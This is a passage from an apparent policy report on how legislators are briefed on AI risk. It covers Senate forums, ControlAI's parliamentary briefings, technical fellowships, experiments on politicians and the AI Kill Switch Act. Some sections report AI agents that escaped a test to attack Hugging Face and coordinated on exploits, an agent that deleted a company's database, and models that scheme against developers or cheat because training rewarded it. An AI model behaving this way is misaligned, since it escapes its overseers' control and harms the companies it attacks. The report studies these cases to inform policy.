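Either bill would keep the centre in the executive branch. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director under the larger draft. The secretary would also appoint the director under the smaller bill, whose provisions would expire after five years.

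### How far legislators should rely on them

The best argument for relying on the institutes is that they have tested the models. A legislature that built its own laboratory would have to persuade the companies to share their models with it too, and would compete with the institutes for the same few specialists. The institutes also have no product to sell, unlike the companies that brief legislators. When ministers and members work from the same test results, members can at least check whether a minister's policy is consistent with those results.

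The objection to relying on a government institute for advice is that the government chooses what it studies. In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of Britain's institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Alignment risk stayed in its remit, as Kyle's letter and the later research on loss of control show, but other subjects may not. In a Lords debate on jobs in February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether AISI had the expertise to assess wider risks to society, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026).

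Governments also control the institutes' funding. At the January hearing, Representative Haley Stevens complained that the 2026 budget cut $325 million from NIST and would eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory programme. An institute whose parent agency faces such cuts has a strong incentive to study what the administration cares about, even if nobody orders it to.

Legislators can reduce these problems by having their own staff interpret the institutes' work. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before AISI appeared in October, introduces the subject for members and describes researchers' disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Its author works for parliament and does not need a minister's approval. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office has a legal right to see federal agencies' records. A committee could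 ask the office's science team to examine how CAISI tests models and what it has found, and the team would report to Congress rather than to the commerce secretary.

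## Private briefings, and experiments on how politicians respond to evidence

A legislator who wants AI explained this week usually gets a private briefing in the office, because a government audit or a minister's release of an institute's results would take too long. Leaders of a chamber sometimes organise briefings for all its members, but more often a campaign group or a company requests the meeting and chooses the topic.

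### The Senate's closed sessions in 2023

In the summer of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young organised three briefings on AI for their colleagues. The series ended with the first classified briefing on AI for all senators, according to the roadmap that the four published in 2024 as the Senate AI Working Group. In the autumn of 2023 they held nine private AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from company heads, academics and campaigners.

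More than 60 of the 100 senators came to the first forum on 13 September, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), while the House China committee's 2025 hearing on AI drew 16 members. A majority leader who invites the whole Senate to hear guests such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman can reach senators who would never attend a hearing on AI.

They had little chance to ask anything. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) puts the number of guests at more than 20. Even if the session lasted three hours, 20 speakers would have had nine minutes each, with no time left for senators. Elizabeth Warren complained that her colleagues were sitting there and asking no questions, Fortune (2023) reported. Josh Hawley objected to treating the heads of the companies as a source of wisdom on how to regulate those companies. Schumer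 said in defence that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject.

The public learned about the discussion mostly second-hand. A person in the room told Edgerton that Musk had warned about risks to civilisation. Schumer told reporters that participants had agreed on a role for government, support for innovation and safeguards against problems such as bias. A senator who missed the session and relied on Schumer's account would not have learned that anyone had raised loss of control.

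Each later forum covered one subject. The second, on innovation, had 23 invited experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. They included Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and spoke at the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that the guests argued with each other but the senators did not, and that the senators' diligence pleasantly surprised him. Young also said that senators had disagreed less than he expected about the role of government and the protection of workers. But senators could easily agree at such a general level without understanding the technology.

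The eighth forum was about risk. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, lists among the guests Yoshua Bengio, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and has opposed much of the regulation that people like Bourgon want. Senators could therefore hear opposing views in one sitting, unlike the Canadian ethics committee, which spent its hour with two like-minded witnesses. Outsiders can read the guests' written statements but can't check what the senators asked or how they took the answers.

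The four senators who wrote the roadmap urged Congress to work towards spending $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. They also asked committees to assess AGI, probably in part because of the eighth forum. But these four had hosted all nine forums, so the roadmap isn't evidence of what the other senators remembered.

### Sanders's briefing in September 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders organised a smaller briefing on 16 September 2026. He had written to all his colleagues after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as a failure to take the dangers seriously. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reports that Sanders scheduled the briefing from 4 to 5 p.m. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

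Cotra was an excellent choice because she had read what the agents wrote and could correct mistakes about their motives on the spot. But all three speakers believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so senators would have had to ask someone else why other experts are less worried.

The briefing took place, and Cirrone (2026) calls it bipartisan in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Because it was private, it has no official attendance record like a hearing's, and it is not publicly established which senators came. With such a record, a researcher could have compared the questions asked at the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing two weeks later by senators who had attended the briefing and those who had not. According to Responsible Statecraft, an open panel that Sanders held in April drew mainly congressional staff and progressive activists, so the September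 briefing may at least have been better aimed at senators.

Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, almost two weeks before the experts spoke at the briefing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill a week after the briefing, as reported in PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but the idea did not come from the briefing. He organised it to persuade other senators of a view he already held.

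### How ControlAI briefs a parliamentarian

The best-documented private briefings are those of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its British staff meet parliamentarians one at a time, explain the danger and ask them to sign a public statement. Nearly all published information about this work comes from the group or people with ties to it.

Leticia García Martínez leads the work with UK parliamentarians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), her account of the first months, describes a 45-minute meeting, usually with two staff members. She found that starting with "AI poses an extinction risk" invited immediate doubt, since a policy adviser has no authority on the question. Instead, she starts with a one-sentence statement, signed in 2023 by leading AI scientists and company heads, that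 calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and asks what could make the people who build the technology say this.

She explains that developers grow AI systems rather than build them line by line, so even experts understand little of how they work. She adds that companies are now making agents that act with little supervision. She may show a two-minute video from Apollo Research, the testing organisation, about models that scheme against their developers. She also brings opinion polls and newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. At the end she asks for a signature and introductions to colleagues.

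The part about training is accurate and addresses a real gap. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive people. It also deals with the common mistake of thinking that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, which Austria's parliamentary brief on AI encouraged.

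The part of the pitch about Apollo's study is weaker. The study used staged tests, and in most of them the researchers told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The results still matter, because a developer does not want a model to deceive people even when a user gives it a forceful instruction. But a parliamentarian who hears about the scheming and not the instruction will fail the test on evidence.

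García Martínez also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. The comparison supports holding AI companies to the same rule, but the proof would be of a different kind. Engineers know roughly what loads a bridge will carry and can test it with several times as much, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. Requiring proof would therefore amount to a ban for now. ControlAI wants a ban anyway, but a parliamentarian might agree to the rule without realising it would have that effect.

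García Martínez learned to avoid dense technical explanations because people may accept them in the meeting and soon forget them. She wants parliamentarians to be able to explain in their own words why they signed. She also learned to propose a next step early, after one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A parliamentarian's party made less difference to a meeting than their background, for example in computing or in environmental problems that need many countries to cooperate.

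The privacy of the briefings seems to help. Parliamentarians welcomed a setting where they could ask "silly questions", which would be much more embarrassing at a televised hearing. MPs have three to five staff members, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and peers often have fewer or none. For many parliamentarians, the briefing was probably their longest conversation about AI risk so far. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

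### What a signature shows

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from an assessment that lgonza co-wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all of this and conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

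They report more than 160 meetings and a sign-up rate of about 48.5 per cent, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported in May 2025. Better explanations may have contributed, but so did the growing list of colleagues who had already signed. She writes that after the first 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce others, and someone introduced by a trusted colleague is easier to convince than a stranger.

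The rate covers only people who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign. If it applies to about 160 meetings, those meetings produced around 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so signatories would have signed by email or before their meeting had properly started. This estimate is rough because some meetings were follow-ups, but excluding those would only lower the number of signatures from meetings. More than a third of the signatories may therefore have signed before ControlAI had explained anything to them.

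The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it was among the fastest to recruit parliamentarians. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to recruit 246. The comparison is fair in some respects, since ControlAI had only about three people working on the UK parliament and a much less familiar subject. But lgonza and the co-author count 16 months from December 2024, while García Martínez writes that she began asking for signatures in September of that year. They also say that the campaign reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That figure seems to include the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures but to leave those legislatures' other members out of the total. The share at Westminster is closer to 6 or 7 per cent.

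The assessment does not ask what the signatories understood, and the statement cannot tell us. It consists of three short paragraphs:

1. "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs" have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
2. Specialised AI brings growth and better public services, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
3. Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks by delivering on the government's promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

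Anyone can quickly check the first paragraph and agree with it without holding any view of AI, because it only reports what other people have said. The second expresses a view but doesn't explain how the danger would arise, so someone who imagines a system that nobody controls and someone who imagines a hostile government with a powerful weapon could both sign it. The third refers to a promise by the Labour government, so a Labour MP can sign out of loyalty to the government, and an opponent can sign to remind ministers that they have not kept the promise.

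The statement therefore provides almost no evidence of how its signatories would do on the six tests of accuracy. It does not separate misuse from alignment risk, mention training or disagreement among experts, explain the limits of testing, or describe any evidence. It proposes regulation but does not specify what the regulation should require.

García Martínez sees a public stance as a verifiable sign that parliamentarians "understand the issue, care about it, and want others to know". She is right that it is better evidence than compliments, because politicians are polite to almost everyone who visits them. Staff had warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", so signing probably took some courage. But a signature is better evidence that politicians care, or are at least willing to appear to care, than that they understand the issue, because people sign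 petitions about many things they could not explain.

Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords prominent in the campaign, explained her view more fully in July 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, quotes her as saying that companies are racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it might threaten humanity's existence. "We have no idea when these systems could come into play", she added. She also cited as evidence the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed nine days before the article appeared.

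Berger was honest about the timing but did not explain why such a system might be dangerous. She also wanted serious investment in British AI, because the country depends on American and Chinese models. That might be good economic policy, but a British model could have the same unintended aims as an American one. She separately asked for guardrails and global regulation, but did not say what either should involve.

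ControlAI's aim has also moved beyond what people signed. García Martínez writes that the group began to discuss prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future as parliamentarians came to understand the subject better. Some signatories have since called for a ban, but others agreed only to binding regulation, so the 125 can't all be counted as supporters of a prohibition.

The group has repeated the method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea (2026), who testified for ControlAI in Canada. Andrea says the group's work led to the Canadian hearings on superintelligence. If so, that helps explain why so many witnesses there held similar views, since an organisation that persuades a committee to study a subject will naturally have witnesses to suggest.

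### The amendment and the bill

ControlAI's meetings have also led to legislative proposals. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and other MPs from several parties tabled an amendment (NC12) to a government cybersecurity bill. Sobel, who supports the campaign, had drafted it with input from ControlAI.

The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a situation reasonably likely to cause large-scale damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. The definition sensibly depends on the harm and not on who or what caused it, because in the first hours of an attack nobody may know whether a criminal is directing the AI system. Like the kill switch proposed in Congress, though, the power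 would be useful only once someone had noticed the problem. MPs had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza's assessment appeared.

Sobel later introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, provide for monitoring and restricting work leading up to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP without the government's backing, and such bills very rarely become law.

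The bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security through their "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This wording targets loss of control more precisely than any definition based on how clever a system is. The ban would cover development as well as public release, but it is hard to know whether a system has this capability before somebody has built and tested it. The restrictions on earlier stages are meant to solve that problem, so whether the bill would work depends largely on them. Regulators would need something they can measure in advance, such as computing power or how much of a company's research its AI already does.

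In his speech Sobel said that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, and described it as a rogue power under no one's command. Unlike many of the members who spoke at American hearings, he clearly separated alignment risk from misuse. He did not say where such a system's aims would come from. He described its behaviour as if it were already known, although no such system exists, and did not mention that experts disagree.

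It is hard to tell how much of this is Sobel's own understanding, because a campaign group wrote his bill and may have helped with the speech. MPs often get such help, and a member with a few staff could hardly draft a criminal law on AI development alone. Questions from a sceptical colleague would have tested his understanding better than the speech did.

### What companies tell legislators

Much less is known about company briefings. ControlAI publishes how it conducts meetings because it wants others to copy it, while companies have no reason to publish how they conduct theirs. Lobbying records mainly show how many lobbyists the companies employ and how much they spend.

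Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, according to figures compiled by a blogger called Mass_Driver and cited by García Martínez. Together, the four companies had 299 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. According to disclosures to Congress, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta spent about $24 million. But most of these lobbyists also work on taxes, privacy, competition and other subjects, so the numbers overstate how much members hear from the companies about AI. They also don't measure what members hear about risk.

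British ministers have to disclose their meetings with outside organisations. In an assessment, lgonza counted 530 meetings with AI companies or other supporters of the technology across all departments, from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered others by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry representatives together. lgonza acknowledges that ministers are supposed to meet businesses and that a count of meetings does not prove undue influence.

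These figures cover ministers, whereas ControlAI mostly meets ordinary members. Those members don't have to publish their meetings with companies, so the public would not know how often an MP had heard from Google. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with ministers in the same period, so the two sides were to some extent briefing different people. The companies had chosen the more useful audience, because the government drafts most laws.

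Some company meetings become public because of who attends. In June 2026, Sanders and Altman talked privately for an hour about public ownership of AI (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*). In September, AI companies and advocacy groups gave congressional staff comments on an unpublished bipartisan safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Comments at this stage can be very useful, because a company's engineers may be the only people who know that a proposed test would not work. They can also be self-serving in ways that a legislator's aide can't detect. Hearing from both companies and advocacy groups reduces this problem, as long as somebody in the office can judge the technical points they disagree on.

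A company could also explain what a training run rewarded and which warning signs its staff missed, but it can choose not to. ControlAI has every reason to mention a company's failures but generally knows only what has been published.

### Four experiments on politicians and officials

None of the campaigners, companies or senators who organised these briefings has published a test of what legislators learned from them. Researchers have run experiments on how politicians respond to evidence, but none were about AI.

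In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to either a programme or a comparison group. The programme asked offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then put them in touch with researchers who could help. Over about a year, offices in the programme introduced 23 per cent more bills that referred to research than the comparison offices did. Their staff also placed about 7 per cent more value on research as a way to understand issues.

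This is unusually good evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the offices in the programme were already keener on science than the others. But the trial measured whether bills referred to research, not whether they got it right. It also relied on staff to report how much they valued research, and receiving free help may have made their answers more generous.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. They valued large studies more than small ones. In the second, across 1,818 municipalities, the researchers told a random selection of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Receiving this information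 made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters 15 to 24 months later, from a base of about one in three.

An effect that is still visible after more than a year is encouraging, but the mayors may not have needed to remember much to produce it. A mayor who orders the letters the following week and then forgets the study will still count as a success, because the municipality will keep sending them.

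The Danish experiment is more discouraging. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, showed 954 local politicians simple figures, such as how satisfied parents were with two schools, and asked which had done better. They only had to read a small table to answer correctly. When the schools had neutral names, about three-quarters of the politicians did so. Other politicians saw the same kind of figures with one school labelled public and the other private. Roughly nine in ten of them were right when the figures agreed with their views about private providers, but only about half were right when the figures went against those views.

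The politicians' prior attitudes influenced their answers more when they had more figures to read. The researchers had expected that more evidence would be harder to ignore. One explanation is that more evidence gives people more chances to pick what suits them.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied officials, aid practitioners and researchers, many of them at development banks' workshops. They asked participants how well they expected a programme to work, showed them results from studies, and then asked again. The officials changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. They also responded to a result's headline figure while taking too little account of the range of values consistent with the study.

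| Experiment | Participants | What they received | Main result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley and colleagues | 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers | Help with finding and using research on child and family policy | 23 per cent more bills referring to research | Over about a year |
| Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | 1,818 Brazilian municipalities | Evidence that reminder letters raise tax payments | Adoption up by 10 percentage points | 15 to 24 months later |
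| Baekgaard and colleagues | 954 Danish local politicians | Figures that agreed or conflicted with their views | About nine in ten correct if they agreed, about half if they conflicted | During the same survey |
| Vivalt and Coville | Officials, practitioners and researchers | Results of studies of aid programmes | More response to good news, too little to uncertainty | During the same session |

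### What carries over to AI

The American trial seems the easiest to apply. It used real congressional offices and addressed an obstacle that García Martínez also encountered in London, which is that staff have no time to find and read research. A similar service for AI would have more trouble finding independent experts than one for child welfare, which many university researchers study.

The Brazilian mayors had a much easier task than a legislator voting on AI. They learned about one cheap measure, backed by good evidence, which they could introduce without anyone else's agreement. A member of parliament can't order a company to change how it trains its models, and no trial has shown that licensing or a ban on superintelligence would work. Still, the result supports García Martínez's habit of telling parliamentarians what they can do. A small request, such as asking a minister one precise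 question, is probably the nearest equivalent to a reminder letter.

The Danish result matters more as parties take sides on AI. A legislator with no settled view might read a test report much as the Danish politicians read the figures for schools with neutral names. A legislator who has promised voters to beat China, or to stop superintelligence, has a reason to misread it. Asking for a signature at the end of a first meeting could create a similar problem, because it commits parliamentarians publicly before they have heard the other side and may make them less willing to accept a reassuring study later. No experiment has tested this on AI, and signing might equally make them feel obliged to learn more.

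If officials pay too little attention to uncertainty about aid programmes, legislators are likely to do the same with AI, where the uncertainty is far greater. A briefing that gives them one striking experiment, or one clean test result, makes this mistake more likely. It is less clear that legislators share the officials' preference for good news, because many of the officials had an interest in aid programmes succeeding. The legislators most likely to favour good news about AI are perhaps those who have brought a data centre to their district.

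ControlAI could provide much better evidence with little extra effort. It tries to meet every legislator in a country but cannot meet them all at once, so it could draw lots to decide whom to approach first. Independent researchers would then ask the legislators approached first and those still waiting the same few questions, such as whether an AI system can do harm without an ill-intentioned user and what a clean test result proves. With 100 legislators in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in correct answers. The researchers would have to include everyone offered a meeting, even those who refused, because people who accept are probably already more interested in the subject. They could ask the questions again a year later, as long as ControlAI had not yet met the second group.

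## Technically trained fellows, staff and members

A technical fellow works in a legislator's office for a year or more, whereas a private briefing is usually over within an hour. The office therefore has someone to ask when the next company visits or the next incident happens. In the US Congress, outside organisations choose and pay most of these fellows.

### What a fellow does in an office

Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten fellows and seven senior aides for TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on meetings with visitors. Three had written memos or reports for colleagues. Only two had worked on bills, because that work is harder to learn and bills often take longer to pass than a fellowship lasts.

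Fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists, acting as what Shorr calls "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". If a company's representative told an office that a frontier model had passed its safety tests, a good fellow would ask which tests. The fellow would also ask whether the model had shown signs of recognising that it was being tested, which few other aides would know to do.

One fellow noticed within a month that an agency had failed to make legally required updates to privacy protections. Another regularly commissioned studies from Congress's research agencies. A third phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, and sometimes succeeded.

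A technical background doesn't make someone an expert on everything technical. One fellow told Shorr he was wary of "overconfidence in a domain area I actually don't have expertise in". A network security specialist could explain how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but might know little about why training had led them to try. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) reports that TechCongress has also widened its definition of a technologist to include journalists, geneticists and economists. Congress needs such people too, but a count of fellows overstates how many understand frontier AI.

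### The main programmes

TechCongress placed nearly 140 people in Congress between 2015 and early 2026, normally for about a year. By the end of 2025, 35 of its fellows had taken permanent jobs as congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). That is about a quarter of the 130 it had placed by then, though some may have left those jobs since.

The Horizon Fellowship pays for one to two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports more than 80 placements since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and another 35 in 2026. It also says that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service, which is a looser measure than TechCongress's because it includes people who move to think tanks.

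The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, created a group of AI fellows in 2023. Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reports that six of them joined Senate offices for a year. For the 2025–26 term, the AAAS chose six fellows from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025).

Two other programmes train people who already work in government. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for mid-career conservative staff because, its AI policy director told Transformer, it sees a shortage of technical talent "especially on the right". It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

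Stanford University's boot camp for congressional aides lasts three days. Between 24 and 32 aides attended each year from 2022 to 2024, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. The 2026 course began on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Its programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 sessions on subjects such as chips, health care, schools and energy. One hour was on making AI safe and robust, and the last hour of teaching was on AI agents. No session title mentions loss of control, though speakers may have discussed it. The evening speakers included Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and John Hennessy, who chairs the board of Google's parent company.

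### Whose money it is

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to pay for the first AAAS group of AI fellows, and critics of that arrangement fear that the fellows will steer senators towards light regulation. Horizon got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics of this funding fear that Horizon's fellows will draw senators' attention to catastrophic risks and away from harms that AI already causes.

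TechCongress replies to such criticism that none of its funders provides more than 20 per cent of its budget, and that funders have no influence over how it selects, trains or places fellows. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the technology industry for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself".

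The critics have shown who funds the fellows, but not that the funding made their advice worse. Funders can still have influence without instructing anyone, because they decide which subjects get fellows. Regardless of who funds them, fellows who hope to work for an AI company after the fellowship also have a reason to be lenient toward the industry.

Industry-funded trips for permanent staff seem more worrying. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Another group, whose members include OpenAI lobbyists, has paid for visits to AI companies in San Francisco and London, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026).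 Aides can learn a lot by visiting the people who build the technology, but the hosts choose what they see, whereas a fellow returns to the office and soon hears from the other side.

### Pay and turnover

Congress would have to compete on pay to follow Kosar's advice. Horizon (2026) advertises base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The House set a minimum salary of $45,000 for its staff in 2022, after turnover reached its highest level in at least 20 years. Experienced aides earn far more than the minimum, but AI companies can offer shares worth more than any congressional salary.

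High turnover means an office can suddenly lose its understanding of AI. One fellow Shorr interviewed was only two months into the job when their closest colleague left, and had to fill in until the office found a replacement.

Congress could easily lose the expertise it gained when five TechCongress fellows became staff in 2025. Two of them went to work for Senator Cynthia Lummis and Representative Jan Schakowsky, who both leave Congress in January 2027. Two joined committees, where staff are often replaced when the majority changes, as it will that month. Fellows who become staff also have other subjects to cover. The aide in Schakowsky's office was hired to cover labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technology.

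### Satisfaction and learning

Shorr's evaluation is favourable, but he says it did not set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses. He asked interviewees whether colleagues or members had come to understand technology better, but the published findings give no count of the answers. The findings include praise, such as a supervisor's remark that having a fellow was like going from ordinary television to high definition.

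Stanford HAI similarly quotes a participant who left its boot camp with "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks". The quote doesn't show how much the participant learned, since an aide who had merely enjoyed the trip might write the same thing. Stanford could measure learning by asking aides a few questions before the course and again six months later. Even the randomised trial by Crowley and colleagues did not test what anyone had learned.

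### Foster, Beyer and Lieu

A few members have technical training of their own. A January 2026 survey of Congress singled out Bill Foster, Don Beyer and Ted Lieu for combining such training with concern about AI safety.

Foster programmed neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s. He has repeatedly warned that models can learn to deceive, citing evolution and the behaviour of current models, but his legislation has mostly dealt with other problems. In 2025 he co-led a bill to verify the location of exported AI chips, which could help stop smuggling but would not affect what a model learns to do. He also served on the 2024 Task Force. In autumn 2026 he backed the bill to restore a technology assessment office and joined the new safety caucus.

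Beyer has been one of the most consistent members on AI. In December 2023 he and Anna Eshoo proposed requiring developers to disclose information about how they train their models. The next month he joined Lieu and two Republicans on a bill to make federal agencies and their suppliers follow official guidelines on AI risk, as Falls Church News-Press' *Reps. Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinary Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024) reports. By November 2026 he was co-chairing the safety caucus. He has rejected the common reassurance that people could always unplug a dangerous system. He has presumably learned from his studies how training can produce unintended aims, but he rarely explains this in public.

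Lieu's views have changed the most. In January 2023 he used ChatGPT to write a congressional resolution on AI and called for a new agency to regulate the technology. In 2024 he asked what harm a law on frontier models was supposed to prevent. In July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which describes in detail the harms it is meant to prevent.

Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The attack therefore did not prompt the bill. A government order of 12 June that led Anthropic to take two models offline may have, since Lieu also cites it.

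Rep. Ted Lieu's account of the attack improved as more evidence came out. On 23 July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) blamed a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three weeks later, Lieu wrote in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that several agents had shared messages about weaknesses they could exploit.

He explained that the AI was not malicious and "was just trying to finish its homework". He said that if he sent his son to buy milk with $4 and the price had risen to $5, his son would come home without milk, but an AI agent might rob a bank. The example explains very well how a system can do harm without bad intentions. But it leaves out training, so a reader would think the agent lacked common sense, not that training might have rewarded it for cheating.

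Lieu is weaker on evidence. He writes that AI models "will stop at nothing to complete a task", but does not mention that many of the tasks were impossible or that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards. He also quotes an agent's explanation of why it deleted a company's database, which is poor evidence of the cause because a model's explanation of its own actions may be invented.

| Sign of durability | Foster | Beyer | Lieu |
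|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the point over time | Yes, on deception | Yes, on the danger, seldom on its cause | Partly, after doubts in 2024 |
| Raises it unprompted | Unclear, mostly in discussions of AI | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably, since the draft came before the Hugging Face news |
| Uses it in a new setting | Little sign of it in his bills | Caucus work, without much detail | Yes, in legislation |
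| Updates on new evidence | Yes, cites observed behaviour | Yes, but mainly about hacking | Yes, from one model to many agents |

### Whether the kill switch fits the risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

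The bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". This definition describes alignment risk almost exactly, and requires neither a criminal user nor a superintelligent machine. It may be too broad, because a coding agent that cheats on a customer's software test is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the department could receive thousands of trivial reports.

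The bill's coverage is a much bigger problem. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once agents attack a real company, but the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of the attack. Lieu's office still announced that the bill addresses the problems this incident caused.

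A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model, which had no sales the year before, even though people understand new models least. The department could correct this, because the bill lets it revise the definitions.

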